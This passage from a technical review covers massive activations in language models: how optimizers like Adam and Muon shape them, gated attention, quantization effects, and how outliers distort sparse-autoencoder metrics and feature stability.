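Adam's role became visible when they compared its push with the pull of decay. AdamW changes the weights $w$ that write a dimension by $-\eta(u+\lambda w)$, where $u$ is the gradient after Adam's rescaling. To a good approximation, these weights grow only if

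$$-\frac{\langle w,u\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}>\lambda.$$

In Pythia-410M, $\lambda$ is 0.01. With the raw gradient in place of $u$, the left side was only about 0.0001 for the large dimensions, far too small to offset decay. After Adam's rescaling, the left side was above 0.01 for the large dimensions and close to zero for randomly chosen ones. Adam can thus turn a small but steady gradient into a step large enough to offset decay.

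Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by calculating the effect of one more AdamW step at the end of training. The step would have increased the massive activations at every layer of their model. Most of the increase would have come from Adam's stored averages, while weight decay would have reduced it.

Neither result explains which dimensions become the largest. They differ between copies of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds. Within one copy, the three dimensions that ended up largest were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest dimension was first 221, then 308, and then 207 from about step 5,000 onward. The fourth-largest dimension in Pythia-410M later collapsed, but Adam pushed the dimensions that survived no harder than those that collapsed.

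The sink token's activation keeps concentrating in a few dimensions long after it is settled which dimensions will be largest. In Pythia-410M, the top three dimensions held 55% of the token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. These dimensions also partly compensate for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of them lowered attention to the sink by at most 1.5 percentage points, but removing all three lowered it by 8.

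### Does a division of labour fit the evidence?

If attention and normalization give the model a use for a long vector and Adam concentrates that vector's length on a few axes, softmax-1 should mainly shorten the first token's vector and OrthoAdam should mainly spread it across more axes. Kaul and colleagues didn't report lengths, but we can estimate them roughly from their figures. When one entry holds a share $p$ of a vector's squared length, the kurtosis is about $dp^2$, where $d$ is the vector's width. For the 130-million-parameter model, assuming a width of 768, this gives a first-token length of about 7,700 with neither change and 1,600 with softmax-1.

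With both changes, the largest entry was 318 and kurtosis was 10. A vector of length 1,600 spread over many dimensions could produce these figures, so OrthoAdam may have rotated the vector away from the axes without shortening it much. This estimate is crude because the published figures are averages over layers, but it agrees with the proposed division. In the SOAP experiment by He and colleagues, kurtosis fell while token vectors stayed very similar to one another, which also agrees with the division.

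The effects of changing normalization are also consistent with this explanation. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues limited block outputs or replaced RMSNorm, the largest activations shrank, but attention heads still formed sinks in other ways.

OrthoAdam's effect on its own is harder to explain. With ordinary softmax, it left first-token kurtosis at 446 in the GPT-2 model and changed nothing in the Llama-style one, even though neither model had a separate normalization scale for each dimension. If Adam alone concentrated the first token's vector along the coordinate axes, rotating Adam's coordinates should have spread the vector out with either softmax. Something else must align it with the axes when attention heads need a sink, and the experiments don't identify what.

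Adam also affects the length of these vectors, not only the axes they lie along. In the toy task of Guo and colleagues, training with SGD instead of Adam removed the extra length. In Pythia-410M, the large dimensions seem to withstand weight decay only with Adam's rescaling. The optimizer and weight decay therefore help determine both the length and the direction of a long vector, while attention and normalization make it useful or keep it from raising the loss much.

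This version still does not explain the context-length result, and its evidence on vector length under SGD comes from a toy task. A stronger test would be to train large models with each combination of optimizer, normalization and softmax, and report the length of the first token's vector as well as its kurtosis.

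## Can a model be trained without outliers, and does it learn different things?

Language models can learn without extreme activations. One model with 1.4 billion parameters developed almost no outliers while training on a trillion tokens. Gates on attention heads also keep activations much smaller, even when the model is trained with AdamW. Both kinds of model predict text about as well as ordinary ones. It is harder to tell whether they represent text differently, because the methods that remove outliers change other things too.

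### Three changes to the training recipe

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, changed three things in a Llama-style model:

- Muon replaced Adam for the weight matrices inside the layers. This slowed training by about 2% but needed a third less memory.
- Each RMSNorm had a single scale. It still had to be learned, because one fixed value slowed early training and another made later training unstable.
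- A learned square matrix mixed the dimensions just after the word embeddings, and another did so just before the final matrix. Adam still trained the embeddings, since using Muon there would have slowed training by a further 6%, and the mixing spreads out any outliers that Adam creates. After training, engineers can multiply the two matrices into their neighbours, which leaves a model of the usual design.

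To see which changes mattered, they trained several versions on 100 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy over ten benchmarks, where guessing would score about 25%. In the 4-bit columns, the weights, activations and stored keys and values are all 4-bit.

| Training | Excess kurtosis | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, 4-bit | Perplexity, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5% | 26.8% | 80,000 |
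| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5% | 29.0% | 10,000 |
| Muon, including the embeddings | 361.35 | 41.0% | 26.3% | 800,000 |
| All three changes | 0.04 | 41.4% | 37.5% | 19.6 |

Muon alone barely reduced kurtosis. Adding one of the other two changes lowered it to 67 or 703, depending on the change, and only all three together kept it near zero throughout training. At 16 bits, the model with all three changes had a perplexity of 11.2, compared with 11.4 for the Adam model, so the changes did not worsen its predictions.

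*Beyond Outliers* (2025) also supports a partial role for Muon in reducing outliers. Among the optimizers it compares, Muon consistently gave the lowest ratio of largest to median activation, but higher learning rates raised the ratio for every optimizer.

*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that the optimizer's contribution still has to be separated from the architecture's. Park and colleagues' comparison separates the two only partly, because it has no Adam model with both architectural changes. Kaul and colleagues' models fill some of this gap. They used single-scale RMSNorm, and training with Adam still produced a first-token kurtosis of 1,657 at the same model size.

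The table also shows that lower kurtosis does not always mean better 4-bit performance. Also using Muon for the embeddings reduced kurtosis to 361, but that model had the worst 4-bit perplexity of the four.

### A trillion tokens

Park and colleagues then trained the Adam version and the version with all three changes on a trillion tokens each. Kurtosis stayed low throughout the second model's training. With simple 4-bit rounding, the second model scored 35.7% on the ten benchmarks, while the Adam model scored 26.5%, which is close to guessing.

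At full precision, however, the Adam model was slightly better, with 45.9% against 44.4%. It led on nine of the ten benchmarks, including school mathematics problems (14.5% against 10.5%). This gap did not appear at 100 billion tokens. Imperfect tuning could explain a difference of 1.5 points, since each optimizer needs its own learning rate and each had only one long run. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that outliers bring a small benefit that appears only in longer training.

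Much of the damage from rounding the Adam model to 4 bits occurred because its large values lay along a few coordinate axes. With simple rounding, the model had a perplexity of 14,476 on Wikipedia text. SpinQuant, a compression method that learns rotations for a finished model, reduced this to 14.9. The same method reduced the outlier-free model's perplexity from 45.9 to 13.7. The Adam model therefore contained the information needed to predict well, but simple rounding had destroyed it.

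The outlier-free model had no activations more than six standard deviations from the mean, but it kept its attention sinks: many heads still attended heavily to the first tokens. In the Adam model, the queries and keys of these heads had very large values in a few dimensions, and most ordinary tokens received strongly negative scores. In the outlier-free model, the large values were spread over many dimensions and the scores were more balanced.

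Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a sink with a score of 0 among tokens at −10 gets the same weight as a sink with a score of 10 among tokens at 0. A sink therefore doesn't require a massive activation along an axis. Park and colleagues did not report the length of the sink token's vector, so the vector may still be unusually long.

### Gates on attention heads

Another approach gives each head a direct way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a project led by Alibaba's Qwen team, multiplied each head's output $y$ by a gate that depends on the current token:

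$$y' = y\odot\sigma(xW_\theta),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the token's normalized vector and $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix. If the input to $\sigma$ is −5, only 0.7% of the head's output gets through.

They tested this with AdamW on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many feed-forward blocks, which uses about 2.5 billion parameters per token. They trained the model on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

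| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One per entry of a head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the value vectors instead | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned, but the same for every token | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| One per entry, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

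The last row is good evidence for the no-op account, because a gate that can't fall below 0.5 can't turn a head off, and the sink stayed almost as strong as before. Gating the value vectors reduced the largest activation to 125 but left a substantial sink, which is further evidence that sinks can exist without massive activations.

The loss of the sink explains at most part of the improvement in perplexity, because the limited gate achieved nearly half of the full gate's improvement with the sink still in place. Qiu and colleagues also credit the gate's nonlinearity. A head applies its value matrix and then its output matrix, which together amount to a single matrix of limited rank. A nonlinear step between them lets the head compute more. Normalizing each head's output, with no gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847, achieving about two thirds of the full gate's improvement.

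The largest activation is weak evidence about ordinary outlier dimensions, because a value of 94 could still be far above the typical value in its layer.

Gates also worked in longer training and on longer texts. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens reached a perplexity of 6.13 with gates and 6.18 without. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 on a long-text benchmark at that length and the ordinary one 79.5. When the researchers then adjusted the position encoding to allow 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at the new length and the ordinary one 31.7. This counts against the suggestion that models need sinks to learn from long texts. Alibaba later used gated attention in its Qwen3-Next models.

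### Activations in current models

The size of massive activations can change sharply from one generation of a model family to the next. In a May 2026 survey of maximum activations, Chen and colleagues followed the Qwen family at three sizes. The largest activation rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, then fell sharply in Qwen3.5. Three Qwen3.5 models had peaks of 122, 132 and 956, too low relative to their typical activations to count as massive. Gemma's peaks grew from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 at both sizes compared.

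Mixture-of-experts models had much lower peaks than ordinary models of similar total size. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 1,512, while the ordinary Qwen3-32B reached 35,328. A Qwen3.5 pair differed by a factor of 14. These are only two pairs, and the models may also have differed in their training.

Longer training doesn't consistently raise or lower the peak activation. In Ling-mini, a model with published intermediate versions, the peak rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. But Shangwen Sun and colleagues found a lower peak when they trained their 7-billion-parameter model for twice as long. Instruction tuning had a modest effect in Qwen2.5. The peak stayed the same at 1.5 billion parameters, rose by 0.5% at 7 billion and fell by 28% at 32 billion. Massive activations in these models therefore come mainly from pretraining.

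Chen and colleagues did not identify the causes of these differences, and their survey includes none of the best-known models trained with Muon. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 as examples of large-scale training with Muon. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and was trained with a variant called MuonClip. Switching to Muon may not have been enough to remove outliers from such models, since Muon by itself left a kurtosis of 1,575 in Park and colleagues' experiment.

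### Changing the optimizer after pretraining

Fine-tuning an existing model with Muon doesn't seem to remove its outliers. Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, tried this on SigLIP-2, an image-and-text model pretrained with AdamW, and large outliers remained. They had more success with a penalty on the singular values $\sigma_i$ of selected weight matrices:

$$\frac{\lambda}{n+1}\sum_i \sigma_i^{\,n+1},\qquad n>1.$$

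The penalty targets the largest singular values because they produce most of the outliers. In two SigLIP-2 layers, the three strongest singular directions accounted for 95% and 99% of the largest activation. Setting $n=1$ would give ordinary weight decay, which pulls on a singular value of 10 ten times as hard as on a value of 1. With $n=2$, the pull is 100 times as hard. Fine-tuning a pretrained model with the penalty greatly reduced the outliers without retraining from scratch, and it improved 4-bit accuracy on ImageNet by up to 7%.

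Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026), in *Advancing Model Refinement*, originally reported that Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four of eight language-model fine-tuning tasks. According to their correction notice, the training software had replaced both optimizers with its own version of AdamW, so the comparison provides no evidence about Muon. The differences, at most 2.6 on a kurtosis of about 150, only show roughly how much kurtosis varies between AdamW runs with different settings.

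Muon can also work poorly for fine-tuning a model that was pretrained with Adam. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) attributes this to the optimizers' different implicit biases, meaning that they tend towards different kinds of solution. If this is right, a model's weights depend on its optimizer in ways that affect later training.

### Equal loss, different representations

If a model without outliers reaches the same loss as an ordinary one, outliers aren't necessary for predicting text at that scale. The two models may still represent text differently, because the loss depends only on the output probabilities, and many different sets of internal vectors can produce the same probabilities. For example, a rotated copy of a model has different values in every dimension but the same loss.

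Differences can also go deeper than a rotation. Ruan and colleagues proved this for a simple classifier with a single weight matrix. Its classes come in groups, as dog breeds belong to the larger group of dogs. Each input has a part of size $a$ that it shares with its group and a part of size $b$ that belongs to its own class. Let $\rho$ be the strength with which the trained model separates groups, divided by the strength with which it separates classes inside a group. With $n$ classes per group, very small steps and no momentum,

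$$\rho_{\text{Muon}}=\sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}},\qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}}=1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

If $a=b$ and $n=100$, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. The model trained with Adam relies much more on the difference between groups than the one trained with Muon, even when both have the same loss.

The theorem also compares effective rank, which measures how many directions a set of vectors uses. If direction $i$ holds a share $q_i$ of the vectors' total squared length, the effective rank is

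$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Big).$$

The effective rank equals $k$ when $k$ directions have equal shares. For 100 groups of 100 classes, the ratios above give an effective rank of about 1,960 for Muon and 109 for Adam. A rotation can't change effective rank, so the two representations differ by more than a change of axes. The classifier has no attention, normalization or residual stream, so this example shows that the optimizer can change a representation without sinks or massive activations.

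### Comparing features learned by Muon and Adam

Ruan and colleagues also compared the two optimizers on real networks. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million parameters on web text, and a small image transformer, ViT-S, on ImageNet. They used the same architecture, data and training budget for both optimizers, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They then tested the models on misspelled text and corrupted images, and adapted them to new tasks.

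| Test | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on misspelled text, 124M | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| Perplexity on misspelled text, 354M | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| Accuracy on corrupted images, ViT-S | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Perplexity after fine-tuning on Alpaca instructions, 124M | 16.3 | 15.1 |
| Accuracy at identifying car models, ViT-S | 44.8% | 46.4% |
| Effective rank, 124M | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Effective rank, 354M | 28.3 | 29.7 |
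| Effective rank, ViT-S | 1.9 | 6.9 |

Muon did better on every test in the table, but the evidence is much stronger for some results than for others. On misspelled text, the smaller GPT-2 models differed by far more than the variation between three training runs. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the difference of 1.1 was not much larger than the standard deviations of 0.8 for Adam and 0.6 for Muon. Muon's gain in effective rank was 44% in the smaller GPT-2 model and 5% in the larger one, though the larger model was trained only once with each optimizer.

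For the image tests, the researchers kept the network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features. The better scores on new images therefore reflect what the network had already learned. For the language tests, they fine-tuned the whole model, so the result also depends on how easily its weights could change.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of outliers, which Ruan and colleagues did not measure. They also matched the models by training budget instead of loss, and a model that predicts ordinary text better will usually handle misspelled text better too. They trained the language models without weight decay, which normally limits massive activations, so the Adam models may have had larger ones than usual.

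Effective rank can also mislead because one very long sink vector can make the activations as a whole look compressed. If ordinary tokens spread their squared length evenly over 500 directions, adding a sink vector in a new direction that holds 96% of the total squared length lowers the effective rank from 500 to about 1.5. Ruan and colleagues included every token position for their language models, so Muon's higher score could mean that ordinary tokens have more varied representations, or only that the sink tokens have shorter vectors. Reporting effective rank without the sink tokens would help separate these possibilities.

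A better test of outliers would keep the optimizer fixed. Park and colleagues' ablation includes a suitable pair of models, both trained with Muon on the same data. They reached perplexities of 11.4 and 11.2, but one had a kurtosis of 1,575 and the other 0.04. If the two models learned different features for ordinary tokens, the optimizer could not be the reason, but the changes to normalization and the embeddings could be. Gated and ungated models trained with AdamW allow a similar comparison, although a gate also changes what each head can compute.

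## Do outliers make a model's features harder to interpret?

Outliers distort several tools that researchers use to interpret neural networks. A few very long vectors can make a poor reconstruction of a model's activations look nearly perfect, or make unrelated words look alike. Simple corrections for scale fix much of this, which suggests that the representations of ordinary tokens are often clearer than they look without the corrections. Some problems remain, but outliers don't seem to be their main cause.

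### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

A single dimension of the residual stream often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for other directions that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector $x$ from a few of them:

$$\hat x = b+\sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a learned constant, $d_j$ is the unit-length direction of feature $j$, and $z_j\ge 0$ is the feature's strength at this token. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. If a feature is active mainly on legal terms, for example, researchers can take its direction as the model's representation of legal language.

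Researchers usually judge SAEs by two scores. Variance explained measures how closely $\hat x$ matches $x$, relative to how much $x$ varies between tokens. Ablation damage measures how much the model depends on one feature. To compute it, researchers set $z_j$ to zero, pass the altered reconstruction to the rest of the language model and record the rise in loss. They often study the features whose removal raises the loss most.

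In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested both scores on ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from the middle of each model, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE had four times as many features as the model had dimensions, with 64 features active per token. They repeated the training with different random seeds.

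Massive activations distort both scores because they make the activations vary mostly along one direction, which also makes the middle layers look compressed. This direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in these models. Subtracting the average vector, as Delisle and Tan did before training, hardly changes this, because if one token in 1,000 has a very long vector, the average contains only a thousandth of it.

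### How an SAE can explain 99.96% and still miss a third

Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance. An SAE's error has one part along PC1 and another part perpendicular to it, so the total unexplained fraction is a weighted average:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

Here $U_{\text{PC1}}$ is the unexplained fraction of the variance along PC1, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained fraction of everything else. The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

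$$\frac{U_{\text{rest}}}{U_{\text{total}}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

If PC1 holds 90% of the variance, the reported score understates the remaining error by a factor of 10, and at 99%, by a factor of 100. This approximation matched the measured ratios to within 0.2%.

| Model | PC1's share | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% |
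| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAE looks best of the five by the usual score, explaining 99.96% of the variance, but it performs worst outside PC1. Performance outside PC1 matters because PC1 holds little of what researchers want to interpret. In Pythia-1.4B, a token's position along PC1 is almost the same as the length of its vector. Classifiers for a text's topic or sentiment were just as accurate after Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the activations.

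Rebuilding the activations from principal components, with as many active coefficients as the Qwen SAE used, left at least 47% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The SAE's error of 33% therefore doesn't mean that it failed.

### Important features that don't recur

If SAE features reflect something real in a model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find many of them again. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in the second SAE. In GPT-2, about 47% of all features were shared. The most important features, as measured by ablation damage, recurred less often. An average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features chosen at random.

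Four other models gave similar results, with 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 missing. In seven of the ten models, the top 50 recurred less often than features in general. The two Gemma models showed the opposite pattern, with 87% and 92% of their top features shared. PC1 held less of the variance in these two models than in the others. Across all ten models, PC1's share of the variance had a correlation of −0.93 with the proportion of the top 50 that were shared.

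The problem is concentrated at the top of the ranking. Across all features, those that caused more damage when ablated were slightly more likely to recur in every model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, likewise found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The two papers' findings are compatible because a few dozen unstable features can fill the top 50 without changing the overall trend among thousands of features.

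### Many ways to rebuild one direction

The unstable features arise because an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many equally good ways. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. Two features that lean towards $v$ from opposite sides,

$$d_+=\cos\theta\,v+\sin\theta\,u,\qquad d_-=\cos\theta\,v-\sin\theta\,u,$$

add up to $2\cos\theta\,v$, because their sideways parts cancel. With equal strengths, they can rebuild any positive amount of PC1 exactly. (Another pair can cover negative amounts.) There are infinitely many choices of $u$ and $\theta$, and TopK doesn't favour any of them as long as the number of active features stays within the limit.

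Suppose the PC1 component has length 1,000 and $\theta$ is 80 degrees. Each feature then needs a strength of about 2,880. If another run uses a different perpendicular direction, its features have a cosine similarity of 0.03 with the first pair, far below the 0.7 needed to count as shared.

The example also explains the high ablation damage. Setting one of the two features to zero removes half of the PC1 component, a change of 500, but it also creates a sideways error of about 2,840 because the two features' sideways parts no longer cancel. Most of the damage comes from this error, so the damage is weak evidence of what the language model uses.

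Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the sideways part of each top feature, so that PC1 stayed intact. In Qwen, this reproduced 92% of the damage from removing whole features one at a time. When they removed all 50 together, so that much of the sideways error cancelled, the sideways parts alone caused only 35% as much damage as the whole features. The PC1 parts alone caused 78%. (The two figures need not sum to 100%, because loss doesn't rise in proportion to the change.)

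Each SAE had between 38 and 106 of these partly aligned features, about 1% of the features in use. But at tokens with massive activations, they filled about 63 of the 64 places in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, leaving almost none to represent anything else about the token.

The ranking also depends on how researchers remove a feature. Delisle and Tan tried replacing an active feature's strength with another value it takes when active, instead of setting it to zero. In GPT-2, this raised the shared portion of the top 50 from 5.5% to 83% with the same SAEs. But in Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% were shared, so this gentler ablation isn't a general solution.

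### Repairing the features

The most direct fix is to remove PC1 before training the SAE. For each token, Delisle and Tan subtracted the component along PC1, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the component back to the reconstruction. The language model still receives the large values it relies on, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct them.

For an existing SAE, researchers can instead leave features partly aligned with PC1 out of the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded every feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use. The table gives the percentage of features that recurred in another run.

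| Model | Top 50, standard | Top 50, partly aligned features excluded | Top 50, PC1 removed | All features, standard | All features, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 46.6 | 44.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 62.9 | 58.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 47.8 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
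| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 58.1 | 60.6 |

Removing PC1 also reduced the reconstruction error outside PC1, by 34% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested. When the SAE's output replaced Qwen's real activations, the loss rose by 0.065 instead of 0.115. Part of the gain could come from the PC1 component, which acts as a 65th coefficient. But with only 63 active features plus PC1, 99% of the improvement in reconstruction remained in Qwen, and 68% to 80% remained in three other models.

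Another fix keeps PC1 in the data and penalizes the sum of the strengths, $\beta\sum_j z_j$. In the 80-degree example, the two features need a total strength of about 5,760, while one feature pointing along PC1 needs only 1,000, so the penalty favours aligned features. With $\beta=0.3$, sharing among GPT-2's top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

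With the penalty, different runs tended to find the same partly aligned features, though not quite in the way this example suggests. The number of these features rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. An older SAE design with such a penalty built in shared 95% to 100% of its top features between runs in all eight models tested. The instability therefore depends on the SAE as well as the outliers. It appears when PC1 is dominant and the training objective limits the number of active features but not their strength.

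### Are the repaired features easier to understand?

A feature can recur in every run and still be hard to interpret, so Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each feature from passages where it was active. A second model then used the description to predict where the feature would be active in new text. A prediction score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Top 100, standard | Top 100, PC1 removed | Random 100, standard | Random 100, PC1 removed |
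|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The random features were about as easy to describe with the repair as without it, so outliers had not made features in general harder to interpret. In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, the ranking had mostly selected features that described nothing in particular. The gains in these three models were smaller when the two language models swapped roles, and in Llama the repair lowered the score in both arrangements.

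The repaired ranking also picked out more useful features. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 and changed their strengths to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the standard ranking, this never worked in Pythia-1.4B. It worked in 32% of cases after they excluded partly aligned features and in 38% after they removed PC1. The success rate stayed below 10% in GPT-2 and Qwen, and in Gemma-2-2B it was about 65% with any of the rankings.

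Even after the repair, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred in a second run, roughly the same as before, so outliers can't be the main reason that SAE features differ between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest a more general version of the same ambiguity. They found that unstable features, taken together, span much the same low-dimensional spaces in different runs, so two SAEs can learn the same plane but represent it with different pairs of axes.

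The practical effect of outliers depends on how developers prepare the activations. In the published SAEs from Llama Scope, the first Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 release, the error outside PC1 was typically 2% to 5% larger than the total error. OpenAI, for example, first rescales every token's vector to the same length. The error outside PC1 was about twice the total for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times the total for Qwen Scope. But the Qwen Scope developers had excluded extreme tokens from training, and excluding about 0.8% of tokens from the evaluation closed nearly all the gap in the early and middle layers.

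Leaving out the first token is enough in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, where it lowers the first principal component's share of the variance from about 97% to 3% or 4%. It doesn't work in Qwen-2.5-7B, the most affected model, where the share stays at 99.7%.

### Features that never become active

A large constant value causes a different problem, which is that some features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are dead, meaning they are never active on any input. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) used identical settings for SAEs on two models. Almost no features were dead in the SAE for GPT-2, but 72% were dead in the SAE for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. A dead feature is hard to revive because no gradient reaches its own weights.

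They traced most of these deaths to dimensions that are large and nearly constant across all tokens. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a feature's initial weight on the large dimension is −0.01, that dimension always contributes −10 to the feature's input. The other dimensions typically change the input by only about 1, so the input stays below zero and the feature never becomes active. A weight of +0.01 instead keeps the input positive at every token.

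In general, let $\mu$ be the mean activation vector and $w_i$ the initial weights of feature $i$, a random vector of length 1. The feature's input is

$$w_i\cdot x=\underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{constant}}+\underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{varies by token}}.$$

In a space of $d$ dimensions, the constant part differs between features with a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$. The varying part typically has a standard deviation of $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviations of the dimensions. The ratio of the two is

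$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}.$$

Among 100,000 tokens, the largest value of the varying part will be about $C=4.26$ standard deviations above zero if it follows a bell curve. A feature is therefore dead if its constant part is more than $C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$ below zero. The probability of this is

$$P(\text{dead})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below $t$.

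In a TopK SAE, a feature must also rank among the $k$ strongest at some token. With 8,192 features and $k=64$, this requirement raises the formula's value to about $\Phi(2.42-C/\gamma)$. The approximation works well when $\gamma$ is above about 3.

| $\gamma$ | Input below zero at every token | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | – |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, and its SAE started with about 98% of its features dead. Simon and colleagues compared $\gamma$ with the share of dead features in 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genome models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for features whose input never rose above zero and 0.89 for features that never ranked among the top activations.

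The first formula predicted too many dead features in some layers with heavy-tailed activations. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the varying part typically peaked at 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, which was enough to activate some features that the formula counted as dead. Heavy tails within a dimension can thus prevent some of the dead features that a large constant mean would otherwise cause.

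An SAE subtracts a learned constant from its input, so it can learn to cancel the mean during training. But this takes a long time when the mean is large. In artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

Subtracting the mean from the start works much better. At the beginning of training, it reduced dead features from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3 and from 98% to less than 5% in AlphaFold3. The surviving features were also more informative. In ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 features and mean subtraction matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 features and no mean subtraction matched 73.

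Subtracting the mean does not always prevent dead features. In some models, a few extremely long token vectors distort the mean. In one layer of the image model DINOv3-B, subtracting the ordinary mean raised the share of dead features from 58% to 92%, while subtracting a geometric median, which extreme tokens hardly affect, lowered it to zero. In the genome model Evo1, 73% of features were still dead at the start after mean subtraction, because four directions held 99% of the variance. Rescaling all directions to equal variance revived them.

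Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features for all the language models they tested, so dead features are a weaker argument against the interpretability of language models than of protein models. Subtracting the mean doesn't solve the PC1 problem, since Delisle and Tan found it after doing so. Subtraction removes a value that is constant across tokens, but a massive activation at a few tokens mostly adds variance, which subtraction leaves unchanged.

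### When unrelated words look alike

Researchers knew before the SAE work that a few dimensions can dominate a measurement. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are, multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds the results and divides by the two lengths:

$$\cos(x,y)=\sum_i\frac{x_i y_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

If two vectors both have an entry of 100 in the same position and their other 4,095 entries are unrelated values of +1 or −1, their cosine similarity is about 0.71. This similarity comes from the shared entry, because the products of the other entries roughly cancel.

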